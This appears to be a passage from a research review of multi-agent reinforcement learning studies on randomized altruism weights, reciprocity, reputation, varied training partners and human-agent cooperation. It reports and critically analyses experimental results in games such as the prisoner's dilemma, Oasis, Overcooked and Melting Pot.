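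To test how much the graded weights mattered, Baker shifted the random draws towards 1, until members of a group shared their rewards almost equally. With this near-equal sharing and no noise, reciprocity never emerged. Each agent then knows whether its partner is a full teammate or a stranger, so it can cooperate with every teammate and defect against every stranger without watching how they behave. The standard for reciprocity in this comparison was low: an agent only had to defect once more against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated.

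A further experiment varied what the two agents could see.

| Noise levels | Noisy weights | Agents cooperate with each other | Agents punish a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Different | Yes | Yes |
| Same | Different | Yes | Less consistently |
| Same | Same | No | No |

Noise alone was therefore not enough to produce reciprocity. Part of the explanation is that when both agents saw the same noisy weights, neither could learn anything about them from the other's behaviour. However, graded weights could lead to reciprocity without noise, though less stably, even though both agents saw the same thing in that case too. Graded weights include many cases just above and just below the threshold for cooperation, so habits that agents learn on one side may carry over to the other.

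In each training episode, every agent had a 10% chance of being replaced by an earlier version of itself. This added variety and made reciprocity emerge much more reliably.

### Reputation among three players

In direct reciprocity, an agent responds to how a partner has treated it, and in indirect reciprocity, to how the partner has treated others. Baker tested indirect reciprocity with three agents. In each round, two agents chosen at random played while the third watched. Episodes lasted 20 rounds on average. Each agent had a new random identity code in every episode, so the others could recognize it within an episode but not from earlier ones.

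In one test, Baker replaced one agent with a constant defector or a constant cooperator. The tested agent only watched until the last round, when it played with the replacement for the first time. RUSP agents usually matched the behaviour they had watched. Selfish learners, and agents trained with random weights but no noise, never learned to do this.

A longer test required more memory. The tested agent played a few rounds with another RUSP agent, watched that agent play a constant defector, and then played both. Ideally, it would cooperate with its earlier partner and defect against the defector. In some runs, agents cooperated up to 60% more with the earlier partner, but they were far from perfect. Only agents trained with noise and many old policies showed any sign of tracking reputation. The test also mixes the two kinds of reciprocity, because the agent has already played with one of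 the two partners it must judge.

Baker later allowed negative weights and reported, without giving figures, that reputation then emerged much more stably. Reciprocity can lead a selfish partner to cooperate, but a sufficiently spiteful one will defect whatever happens, so negative weights may make it more useful for agents to remember which partner is which.

*The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) considers a simpler version of the problem, in which a single learner tries to find its best response to a fixed population by following the gradient of its own return. In Baker's experiments, the other agents learn at the same time, so the value of a good reputation changes during training.

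### Pairing up in Prisoner's Buddy

Baker also designed *Prisoner's Buddy*, a game about choosing partners. In each scoring round, five agents each choose another agent or sit out. Two agents that choose each other get 2 each. If an agent's choice is not returned, it loses 2 and the agent it chose gets 1. Agents that sit out get 0. Before each scoring round, the agents have four steps when they can signal choices without reward or penalty.

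Selfish learners formed no pairs and earned nothing, while RUSP agents formed pairs, most of which lasted almost the entire episode. With five agents, at least one is always unpaired, so the highest possible average from stable pairs is 1.6 per round.

In Baker's example of the temptation to switch partners, Alice and Bob are a pair, and Eve starts choosing Alice. If Alice switches to Eve while Bob still chooses her, she gets 2 from the new pair and 1 from Bob's unreturned choice, for a total of 3, and Bob loses 2. But if the payments add up, Alice also gets 3 by staying with Bob while Eve chooses her. She then has no reason to switch in a single round, which suggests that the main difficulty is coordinating on pairs initially.

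Pairs were less stable when Baker did not divide agents into groups and gave every agent a positive weight on every other. Agents may learn to form small teams more easily if they have often been in one. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (2026) describes similar earlier research, in which a network of who "cares about" whom determined how three agents shared rewards. Agents behaved differently under different networks, but that research covered only cooperative games.

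### Oasis and the excluded agent

*Oasis* is a physics simulation in which three agents try to stay alive. Each can have up to 20 units of health and loses 1 per step. The only food source provides between 2.1 and 2.7 units per step, enough for two agents but not for three. Agents can attack each other, and each attack removes 5 units of health. An agent earns a reward of 1 for each step it survives and loses 100 when it dies. A dead agent returns after 100 steps.

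Selfish learners died often, and the deaths were spread about equally among all three agents. RUSP agents died less often and had a higher average reward. With a noise limit of 1, a single agent accounted for up to 90% of the deaths in an episode, because the other two had learned to keep it away from the food.

Baker counts this as a sign of team formation, since two of three identical agents had to choose each other as allies and then stay loyal. The third agent, left without food, survives for about 20 steps and then sits out for 100. In every 120 steps, it therefore earns 20 and loses 100, while each of its rivals earns 120.

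Exclusion may not be the best arrangement for the group. Suppose the food provides 2.4 units per step and all three agents share it. Each loses 0.2 units per step, so full health lasts about 100 steps. If one agent then dies, the other two gain 0.2 units per step and are back at full health when it returns. The group has one death every 200 steps, instead of one every 120 with exclusion, and the agents could take turns dying. This rough estimate ignores fights and travel, and the advantage shrinks when food is scarcer. Sharing would also require each agent to accept its turn to die, which a selfish agent has little reason to do. Still, the estimate shows that a lasting alliance can be good for its members and fall well short of what the group could achieve.

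The excluded agent may also have done nothing wrong. In *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by contrast, agents can cut ties with partners that have defected. A built-in tendency to do so did not produce cooperation by itself. Agents with this tendency still learned to defect, so none of them could learn that dropping defectors and keeping cooperators is beneficial. Exclusion helped only when agents already leaned towards cooperation.

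The NeurIPS referees had doubts about Oasis. One asked in what sense a two-against-one alliance was a good solution, given that all training methods earned similar average rewards in the version they read. The published version reports clearer gains, but the alliances were still imperfect. When Baker trained agents in fixed teams of two against one, the pair controlled the food more consistently and earned more than RUSP agents did.

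### Costs and open doubts

Learning in Oasis was slow. A thousand training iterations took about 3.8 million episodes, and the training ran for roughly half a day on 8 GPUs and 2,000 CPUs. The main experiments had at most five agents. Baker expects larger groups to be much harder to train, because sharing rewards among many agents makes it harder to tell how each agent's own actions affected its reward. Possible remedies include increasing the amount of sharing gradually, as OpenAI Five did, or adding agents over time.

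In Cleanup and Harvest, RUSP agents reached collective returns similar to those of earlier methods, although differences in the learning algorithms prevent a direct comparison. Noise made no difference in these games, so random weights that everyone could see were enough. Baker did not report how evenly the agents shared the work or the apples, although one referee had asked for this, and did not test whether the agents reciprocated.

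Baker compared RUSP only with selfish learning and used a single payoff table for the prisoner's dilemma. According to NeurIPS's meta-review, two of the four referees considered the paper ground-breaking, while the other two did not think it was ready. The meta-reviewer found the results compelling but asked for a theoretical basis and said that the method's robustness was unclear. However, Baker used the same sampling settings in all the experiments, with little tuning, which is some evidence of robustness.

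### One policy with many weights

McKee and colleagues and Madhushani and colleagues gave each agent one fixed weight, so different networks learned different behaviour. In Madhushani and colleagues' "in the matrix" games, agents with higher angles collected a more cooperative mix of tokens, while four separately trained selfish agents collected similar mixes. In RUSP, a single network has to handle every weight, so the altruism weights can be set to zero at test time, whereas an agent that has always had an angle of 75° has never learned how to act without it.

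The drawback is that one network may fail to learn the different behaviours. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) reports this problem in Agar.io, a game in which players control cells that grow by eating smaller ones. Two learning agents can surround prey together, but the larger can also eat the smaller. When Tang and colleagues redrew the reward weights every episode and gave them to a single policy as an input, training was very unstable, and the policy behaved almost the same whatever its weights. They suggest that the algorithm concentrated on the weights that made reward easiest to get.

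This appears to be the closest thing to an independent test of Baker's approach, but it is not a replication. Both agents had the same weights in each episode, without random groups or noise, and the aim was to produce varied behaviour rather than reciprocity. Baker also helped the agents learn by giving the true weights to the network that estimates future reward, which the agents use only in training.

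Tang and colleagues had more success with a separate policy for each set of weights. They picked the best policy and then trained it further on the original, selfish rewards. These are the results in the version of Agar.io that penalises lost mass, averaged over three runs:

| Training | Reward | Joint captures per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish throughout | 1.08 | 0.48 |
| Fully shared rewards | 3.84 | 2.20 |
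| Fully shared, then selfish | 4.34 | 2.03 |

Cooperation here survived further selfish training. This is a harder test than Baker's, because RUSP agents had stopped learning by the time their weights were removed. The result also suggests that weights can help agents find a good equilibrium even if the agents don't need them to stay there.

### Varied partners without altruism weights

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got agents to cooperate by training them with varied partners whose type was hidden, without changing anyone's reward. Their prisoner's dilemma is the same as Baker's with all payoffs halved. A learning agent spent half its episodes with another learner and half with a simple fixed strategy, and had to infer from its partner's moves which kind it was facing. Each fixed strategy consisted of five random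 probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

The learners came to cooperate with each other under two different learning algorithms. They defected if Weis and colleagues told them at the start whom they were facing, or if they trained only with other learners. Cooperation therefore required that partners vary and that their identities be hidden, which fits Baker's reasoning.

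Weis and colleagues explain the result differently. If an agent adapts to its partner within an episode, the partner can exploit it by rewarding it just enough to keep it cooperating while taking the larger share. They confirmed this by freezing an adaptive agent and training a new one against it. When they trained two such exploiters together, each pushed the other towards cooperation, although with one algorithm some runs later returned to mutual defection. Baker did not test whether RUSP agents go through a similar stage.

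Random strategies are easy to write for a game with two actions, but not for one like Oasis, where cooperating takes a long sequence of movements. Random rewards are more practical there, because partners can learn these movements themselves. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) uses this approach to imitate the variety of human partners. One player learns to maximise the task's reward, while its partner learns to maximise a reward of its own that the first player cannot see. The partner knows its own reward, whereas a RUSP agent may be unsure of its own preferences as well as other agents'.

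Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning*, studied reputation using a built-in system for sharing opinions instead of random weights. Each of ten agents keeps a score between −1 and 1 for every other agent. It updates these scores using its neighbours' opinions and its own last two encounters with a partner, then takes them into account when choosing an action. The agents learn both how to score and how to act from extrinsic reward alone, without a rule for what counts as good behaviour. Song and colleagues report that shared standards and cooperation emerged together in several kinds of social network. Their groups are larger than Baker's three players, but the agents get more help from the opinion-sharing system and from training that pulls each agent's scores towards the average of its neighbours'. RUSP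 agents had to keep track of reputations in their networks' memory.

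## How agents trained this way perform with new partners

Varied altruism weights can prepare an agent for new partners in two ways. First, a trainer can give the weights to the agent's practice partners, so that it encounters many kinds of behaviour during training. The agent itself can stay selfish, and researchers test whether the policy it learns works with new partners. Second, the agent can learn a weight of its own in one group and then join another. Researchers then test whether that weight still benefits the agent when its partners have different weights or none. Most of the direct evidence concerns the first approach.

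### A selfish agent with varied practice partners

Madhushani and colleagues tested practice partners in the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and stag hunt "in the matrix", and in Externality Mushrooms. In each game, they trained a population of partners together, one each at −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, with a fifth at 90° in the mushroom game. They then froze these partners and trained a purely selfish best-response agent to earn as much as it could with them. For comparison, they trained another best-response agent with partners that were all selfish.

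In Externality Mushrooms, five players eat mushrooms of four colours. A red one gives a reward of 1 to the player who eats it. A green one gives a smaller reward that everyone shares, and a blue one rewards everyone except the eater. An orange one reduces the eater's reward by 0.1 and can destroy red ones. If everyone eats only red mushrooms, the supply shrinks, because each one eaten produces only 0.75 new ones on average. Partners with low angles ate red mushrooms and sometimes orange ones, while those with high angles ate more green and blue ones.

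Melting Pot supplies its own test partners, which the agents never met in training. Each two-player game has ten test scenarios:

- one partner that always cooperates, one that always defects, and one that is either of these with equal probability;
- a tit-for-tat player, and another that occasionally defects for no reason;
- two that cooperate until the agent has defected once or twice, then defect for the rest of the episode;
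- one that cooperates three times and then always defects;
- two that start by defecting and switch to tit-for-tat, one of them with occasional lapses, once the agent defects against them.

In the mushroom game, either one agent joined four cooperators or four defectors, or two copies of it joined three.

For each scenario, Madhushani and colleagues rescaled the rewards so that the best agent scored 1 and the worst scored 0, then averaged the scores across scenarios. The comparison included an agent that acted at random, which scored 0 in every game, and agents trained directly on the test scenarios.

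| Agent | Stag hunt | Chicken | Prisoner's dilemma | Mushrooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with varied partners | 0.876 | 0.696 | 0.738 | 0.619 |
| Trained with selfish partners | 0.856 | 0.745 | 0.777 | 0.612 |
| Varied partners and their earlier versions | 0.830 | 0.668 | 0.702 | 0.764 |
| Selfish partners and their earlier versions | 0.847 | 0.723 | 0.783 | 0.846 |
| Selfish, no best-response training | 0.850 | 0.723 | 0.754 | 0.660 |
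| Trained on the test scenarios | 0.988 | 0.958 | 1.000 | 0.900 |

Training with varied partners gave better results than training with selfish partners in the stag hunt and, by only 0.007, in the mushroom game. Selfish partners gave better results in Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, by wider margins. The scores come from three training runs and have no error bars. Agents that trained on the test scenarios should be very hard to beat, yet they averaged only 0.900 in the mushroom game, so some other agent beat them in at least one scenario. Quirks of training can therefore change scores by much more than the 0.007 difference in that game.

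The rows with earlier versions use fictitious co-play, in which the agent also practises with copies of its partners saved during training. Madhushani and colleagues used the first copy, the last, and one from when the partner first reached half its final reward. In the mushroom game, this helped far more than varying the angles did, and selfish partners gave the higher score, 0.846 compared with 0.764. Practice with less skilled partners apparently prepared agents better than practice with generous ones. Averaged over the four games, agents trained with selfish partners and their earlier versions scored 0.80. Agents trained with varied partners scored 0.73, slightly below the 0.75 of selfish agents that had no best-response training.

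### What the agents learned to do

In the stag hunt, partners trained without social preferences all learned to forage, so the agent that practised with them always foraged too. The varied partners included both hunters and foragers. An agent that practised with them learned to hunt with hunters and usually forage with foragers, which is the right policy for a selfish player.

It still hunted occasionally when its partner never did. Madhushani and colleagues consider this harmless, saying that both choices give the same reward against a forager, but in their payoff table a lone hunter gets 0 and a forager gets 2. These mistakes may partly explain why such a useful policy led to a gain of only 0.02.

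The agent also learned to respond to its partner in Chicken, where it gave way to defectors and defected against cooperators. An agent trained with selfish partners did some of each regardless of its partner, but scored higher. Its higher score came from giving way more often to test partners that cooperated about 40% of the time. If such a partner's choices do not depend on the agent's, giving way earns 2.4 on average and defecting earns 2.

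The varied partners were mostly strong cooperators or strong defectors, so the agent had little practice with partners in between. It did better against constant cooperators, but most test partners defected or tended to defect. A different set of test partners could reverse the ranking.

### Why the method failed in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, both best-response agents learned to defect against everyone. Partners at −15° and 0° learned to defect and those at 60° and 75° learned to cooperate, regardless of what the other player did. All four angles lie outside the range, about 14° to 34°, in which a player's best choice in a single round depends on what its partner does. A selfish player does better by defecting against either kind of partner, so the best-response agents had no reason to respond to their partners' behavior.

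Six of the ten test partners respond to how the agent treats them. Against tit-for-tat, a constant cooperator is ahead of a constant defector from the third encounter on. The partners the agent practiced with varied in what they did but not in how they reacted, so practice had not prepared it for partners that respond to its behavior.

Adding partners at intermediate angles might not solve the problem. In a single round, their best reply is to defect against a cooperator and cooperate with a defector, the reverse of tit-for-tat, so an agent that practised with them would learn that it gets exploited when it cooperates. The agent needs partners that reward cooperation and punish defection, as Baker's agents did to some extent when they faced fixed strategies.

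All the best-response agents defected against every test partner, so they should have scored about the same, but those trained with selfish partners scored higher. Madhushani and colleagues found this surprising and left the explanation for later work.

### Measuring differences in behaviour

Varied weights can only help if they make partners behave differently. Researchers often measure this with something specific to a game, such as the tokens a player carries. McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, introduced a measure that works in any game, called expected action variation. To calculate it, they:

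1. record game states from episodes played by the populations they want to compare;
2. show each agent the same states many times and count how often it chooses each action;
3. for every pair of agents in a population, compare the two sets of action probabilities in each state;
4. average the differences over all states and pairs.

If π₁(a) and π₂(a) are the probabilities that two agents choose action a in some state, the difference between them is

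½ Σₐ |π₁(a) − π₂(a)|

Suppose one agent turns left 80% of the time and right 20%, and another turns left 30% and right 70%. Their difference is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. The measure is 0 when all agents have the same action probabilities and 1 when no two agents ever choose the same action in the same state. McKee and colleagues describe it as roughly the chance that two randomly chosen agents act differently in the same situation, which is not quite right for agents that act at random. Two agents that each flip a coin choose differently half the time, but their difference is 0 because their probabilities are the same.

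In HarvestPatch, populations of four agents with no social preference scored 0.30 on the measure, as did populations whose agents all had an angle of 45°. When the four angles were 0°, 30°, 60° and 90°, the score rose to 0.37 (p < 0.001). Both sets of angles average 45°, so only the spread differs between them. The 2020 experiment with populations of 30 did not isolate spread in this way at high angles. The HarvestPatch comparison shows that spread makes behaviour more varied, but not whether the group or its members earn more.

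The increase was also modest. Agents without social preferences already differed a good deal, because each started from a different random network and explored on its own. Training more agents had a larger effect. In HarvestPatch, populations of two, four and eight agents without social preferences scored 0.20, 0.36 and 0.49.

### Four games with more varied partners

To test whether variety improves performance, McKee and colleagues varied the size of the population and left out social preferences. They then mixed agents from different populations, for example one HarvestPatch player from one population with five from another. Besides HarvestPatch, they used Traffic Navigation, where eight players try to reach their destinations without colliding; *Overcooked*, where two players share the reward for cooking and delivering soup; and Capture the Flag, where two teams of two compete. The table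 gives Elo ratings, a system from chess, for Capture the Flag and average rewards for the other games.

| Agents in population | HarvestPatch | Traffic Navigation | Overcooked | Capture the Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 191.6 | 56.8 | 199.5 | 751 |
| 2 | 190.5 | 55.7 | 263.6 | 936 |
| 4 | 186.7 | 57.5 | 281.1 | 1,042 |
| 8 | 184.2 | 58.8 | 302.9 | 1,123 |

Behaviour became more varied with population size in all four games, but performance improved only in Overcooked and Capture the Flag. In Capture the Flag, the difference of 372 rating points means that teams from a population of eight should beat teams from a population of one in about 89% of matches. In HarvestPatch and Traffic Navigation, the differences in performance were no larger than chance would produce.

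HarvestPatch is the only mixed-motive game of the four, so this result is discouraging for the idea that variety alone prepares agents for such games. The reason may be the same as in the prisoner's dilemma. If a selfish agent does best by taking the apples it can reach, whoever is around, it learns little from practicing with different partners. However, none of these partners had a social preference, and the agents might have learned more from partners that protected the last apple in a patch.

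New surroundings can affect performance more than new partners do. Overcooked agents trained in a single kitchen scored an average of 359.7 there but only 0.4 in new kitchens. Agents trained in 10,000 kitchens averaged 274.0 in new ones. The tests with mixed populations used the same levels the agents had trained on, so they measured only adaptation to partners.

### Partners with hidden goals

Madhushani and colleagues used partners that differed in how much they valued others' rewards. Altruism weights cannot produce different partners in *Overcooked*, a common test of cooperation with people, because its players share a single reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* instead uses hidden-utility self-play, which applies random weights to events in the game, such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup.

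One kitchen shows why this might help. Its orders are for soup made from either three onions or three tomatoes, and the tomatoes are further away. Agents that train for reward alone all learn to cook onion soup. When such an agent meets a partner who prefers tomatoes, it keeps adding onions to the partner's pot and spoils the soup.

The method works in four steps:

1. The trainer draws random weights for the events and trains a pair of players, one on the resulting hidden reward and the other on the game's real reward.
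2. After many such draws, the trainer counts how often each event occurs with each partner and keeps the partners that differ most.
3. It adds an equal number of partners trained on the real reward, with a bonus for being different from each other.
4. A final agent practises with partners drawn at random from this pool of 36 and learns to maximise the real reward.

The selection of partners and the mix of types both affected how well the final agent performed. When the researchers kept all the hidden-reward partners, the pool grew to 54, but the agent did significantly worse in two of three kitchens because many of the partners were near-duplicates. Without any partners trained on the real reward, the agent did worse in the most complicated of the three kitchens.

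The researchers proved that for any fixed strategy there is some hidden reward under which that strategy is part of an equilibrium. But the proof covers only partners that choose their actions from the current state and do not adapt. This limit is less of a problem in a game with a shared reward than in the prisoner's dilemma, where a partner's reactions make cooperation worthwhile.

With partners that imitated recorded human play, hidden-utility self-play did better than three similar methods in one kitchen and about as well as the best of them in two others. Its advantage was clearer with ten scripted partners that had strong habits: it scored clearly higher with seven and roughly the same with the other three. With a partner that only put tomatoes in pots, it averaged 277.9, while the other methods averaged at most 23.3.

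The researchers also recruited 60 volunteers, in five groups that each played in one kitchen. The volunteers first played freely and ranked the agents by helpfulness, then tried to score as highly as possible. They clearly preferred the agent trained with hidden rewards. In a kitchen with many kinds of order, teams with this agent averaged 382.5, compared with 323.5 for the next best. In the kitchen with distant tomatoes, it was the only agent that ever correctly added tomatoes to a pot half-filled with them. When people there chose onions, it did about as well as the others.

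The gain was therefore largest where people could reasonably want different things, and small where everyone cooked the same soup. To use the method, a designer has to list the events that a person might care about. Training the final agent with such different partners was also unstable until the researchers ran several hundred games in parallel. Because the players shared a reward, the experiment could not test how the agent would deal with a partner who wanted to exploit it.

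### How people respond to selfish and prosocial agents

In three studies from *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022), 501 people played Coins for money with agents at 0° or 45°, which they could exploit. The agents used the linear mix of rewards and had trained only against copies of themselves, so every person was a new kind of partner. The experimenters made half of the agents clumsy by replacing half of their chosen moves with random ones.

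Under the original rules, an agent should leave coins of its partner's colour alone if its angle is above 26.6°, where tan θ = 1/2. At 45°, it leaves them alone even if the partner is taking its coins, and it has no other way to respond under these rules.

In the first study, 101 people played three one-minute rounds with each of four agents, earning ten cents a point. They rated the 45° agents much warmer than the selfish ones, at 2.52 compared with 0.75 on a scale that evidently ran from 0 to 4. They preferred both 45° agents to both selfish ones. Between the two selfish agents, they preferred the clumsy one, perhaps because it took fewer of their coins.

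People tended to prefer agents that seemed warmer, and perceived warmth predicted their preferences better than how much they had earned with an agent. The more competent an agent seemed relative to another, the less people tended to prefer it. A second study with 99 people found the same pattern with all rewards raised by 2 points, so that nobody could lose money.

In the third study, 301 people each played one round with one agent, then chose between playing another round with it and playing alone. Each extra point of warmth roughly doubled the odds that they would stay with the agent, while competence made no clear difference. The choice is stronger evidence than a rating because it took effect in the next round and people's pay depended on it.

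Some participants felt bad about taking advantage of the prosocial agents. One wrote, "It made me feel bad so I tried not to take many points", while another admitted to stealing coins because it was easy. McKee and colleagues note that this guilt conflicts with a 2021 argument by Jurgis Karpus and others that people are keen to exploit benevolent AI. The comments are anecdotes and do not show how often people held back, so an agent that people like may still earn less than a selfish one.

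### Coordination at a crossing

Players who care about each other still need a way to decide who goes first. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, studied this problem in a game similar to Chicken. One player controls a pedestrian and the other a car, both approaching the same crossing. Each starts with 50 points, loses points while changing speed and gains 50 for crossing first. If they collide, the driver ends with −100 and the pedestrian with −150.

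Yang and colleagues estimated each player's SVO angle from moment to moment in 3,456 encounters among 96 people. The tangent of the angle is the other player's reward divided by the player's own, with both rewards estimated from movement. In the smoothest encounters, the two players' angles quickly added up to about 90°, and one player claimed priority while the other yielded. The sum stayed below 90° in encounters that ended in a collision.

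Because of the formula for the angles, this is weaker evidence than it seems that unequal weights help in games like Chicken. Let a and b be the two players' progress so far, and k₁ and k₂ their current speeds, where 1 is average. The tangents are then b/(a k₁) and a/(b k₂). Their product is 1/(k₁k₂), because a and b cancel. Two such angles add up to 90° exactly when this product is 1, so their sum measures only whether the pair as a whole is moving faster or slower than average. If both players move at average speed, the angles add up to 90° even if the players are about to collide.

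Yang and colleagues then wrote a prompt for language models based on three principles: keep the outcome predictable, complement the other player's orientation, and respect whichever player has the advantage. The models were too slow to play live, so the researchers trained small networks to copy the decisions of one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Another 24 people each played 72 rounds against four such networks, without knowing they were playing an AI.

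When paired with people, the network based on the three principles achieved a combined score nearly four times that of a network based on a plain description of the game, and 43% higher than that of two people playing together. People earned more with it than with any of the other networks, averaging 68 points. However, a network based on a prompt that simply put avoiding collisions ahead of crossing first had a combined score only about 11% lower. Yang and colleagues tested the principles separately in replayed encounters and in games between networks, but not with people, so it is unknown how much complementary orientations contributed to the human results.

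The study also suggests that practising only good coordination prepares agents poorly for new partners. A network that imitated only the smoothest human encounters did worse than networks that imitated a wider range, including one that also learned from collisions. Yang and colleagues think the first network never learned to recover when something went wrong. Earlier versions of partners may have helped in the mushroom game for a similar reason.

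### Taking a learned weight into a new group

Best-response agents and agents trained with hidden-reward partners have no altruism weight. In agents that do have one, the weight can be a poor fit for new partners. The table shows the reward in a single round of each "in the matrix" game for an agent at 75°, first with a partner like itself and then with a selfish one. The last column shows what a selfish agent would earn with the same selfish partner. For the stag hunt, the table assumes that altruists hunt together, that selfish partners forage, and that the agent can identify which kind of partner it has.

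| Game | 75° agent, 75° partner | 75° agent, selfish partner | Selfish agent, selfish partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The weight hurts the agent most in the prisoner's dilemma, where it keeps cooperating with a partner that defects. In Chicken, a selfish player would also do best by giving way to a committed defector. The agent's only disadvantage is that it always takes the weaker role, while two selfish players who cannot coordinate average 2.5 each. In the stag hunt, the weight does no harm when the agent knows its partner will forage, but it can when the agent is uncertain. An agent at 75° will hunt even with a partner that hunts only one time in five, and it then averages 0.8 when foraging would have given it 2.

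Methods that keep adjusting their weights might avoid these losses. Under D3C, Gemp and colleagues' method, an agent changes how it shares its rewards when its results get worse. This gives some protection against a new partner, but only while the agent is still learning. Once it stops, it keeps the policy it learned under its last reward mixture.

D3C players did better than constant defectors in the ten-player prisoner's dilemma, but in that game they could defect against only the outsiders. In the main Coins and Cleanup experiments, D3C agents learned alongside each other.

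In another of their games, *Trust-Your-Brother*, a predator with a fixed, programmed strategy chases two prey around a table. The one being chased can escape only if the other moves out of the way. Each prey is penalized 0.01 for moving and 1 for ending a step next to the predator. Two selfish prey have little reason to help each other, but over 1,000 runs, prey using D3C came close to the highest possible total. The game shows that D3C can help agents cooperate under pressure, but it doesn't test whether D3C protects them from an exploitative partner, because both prey used D3C and the predator was an opponent.

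The other methods that adjust weights or gifts provide different kinds of evidence:

- **LASE** had the most direct test, in which a single LASE agent gave less to an unhelpful partner and avoided being exploited by selfish learners. Its gifts follow each partner's latest behaviour, so it does not depend on a weight learned in another group.
- **CoPO** vehicles shared the road with simple rule-based drivers, but this tested the finished driving policy and not the learned distribution of angles, which had already done its work in training. The rule-based drivers were also not designed to exploit the other vehicles.
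- **RESVO** agents learned their roles and gifts together, so their results do not show what would happen if one of them had to work with outsiders who ignored its role or kept its gifts without helping.

Yang and colleagues came closer to testing a lasting social preference with varied partners. They used reinforcement learning to train two agents against opponents drawn at random from a pool of fixed policies, some copied from people and some from language models. One agent was rewarded only for the task's score. The other also received a penalty when the two players' estimated angles did not add up to 90° or when the outcome stayed uncertain, and a bonus for raising the players' combined score.

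By the end of training, the agent with the social terms had an estimated collision probability of about 0.05, compared with 0.15 for the agent trained on its score alone. In a tournament with eight copied policies, the agent with the social terms had the highest individual and combined scores, and it yielded to aggressive opponents when necessary. The agent trained on its score alone also scored well, but largely at its opponents' expense.

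An agent can therefore keep a social preference against aggressive players without ending up worse off, at least in a game where yielding is often the best reply to aggression. But the social agent's reward also put twice as much weight on avoiding collisions, so the angle term may not explain the result. In the tournament, the agent faced only the kinds of opponents it had met in training, and it never played against people.

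None of these experiments took an altruism weight learned in one group, gave it to new agents in a different group, and compared it with a weight learned there. Cleanup would be a good environment for this test. Researchers could learn a weight among cooperative agents, fix it, and train new agents with it alongside partners that never clean. The new agents' own returns would show how much they lose by using the old weight. If partners could also leave, as in the third Coins study, the same test would show whether being sought after as a partner makes up for that loss.
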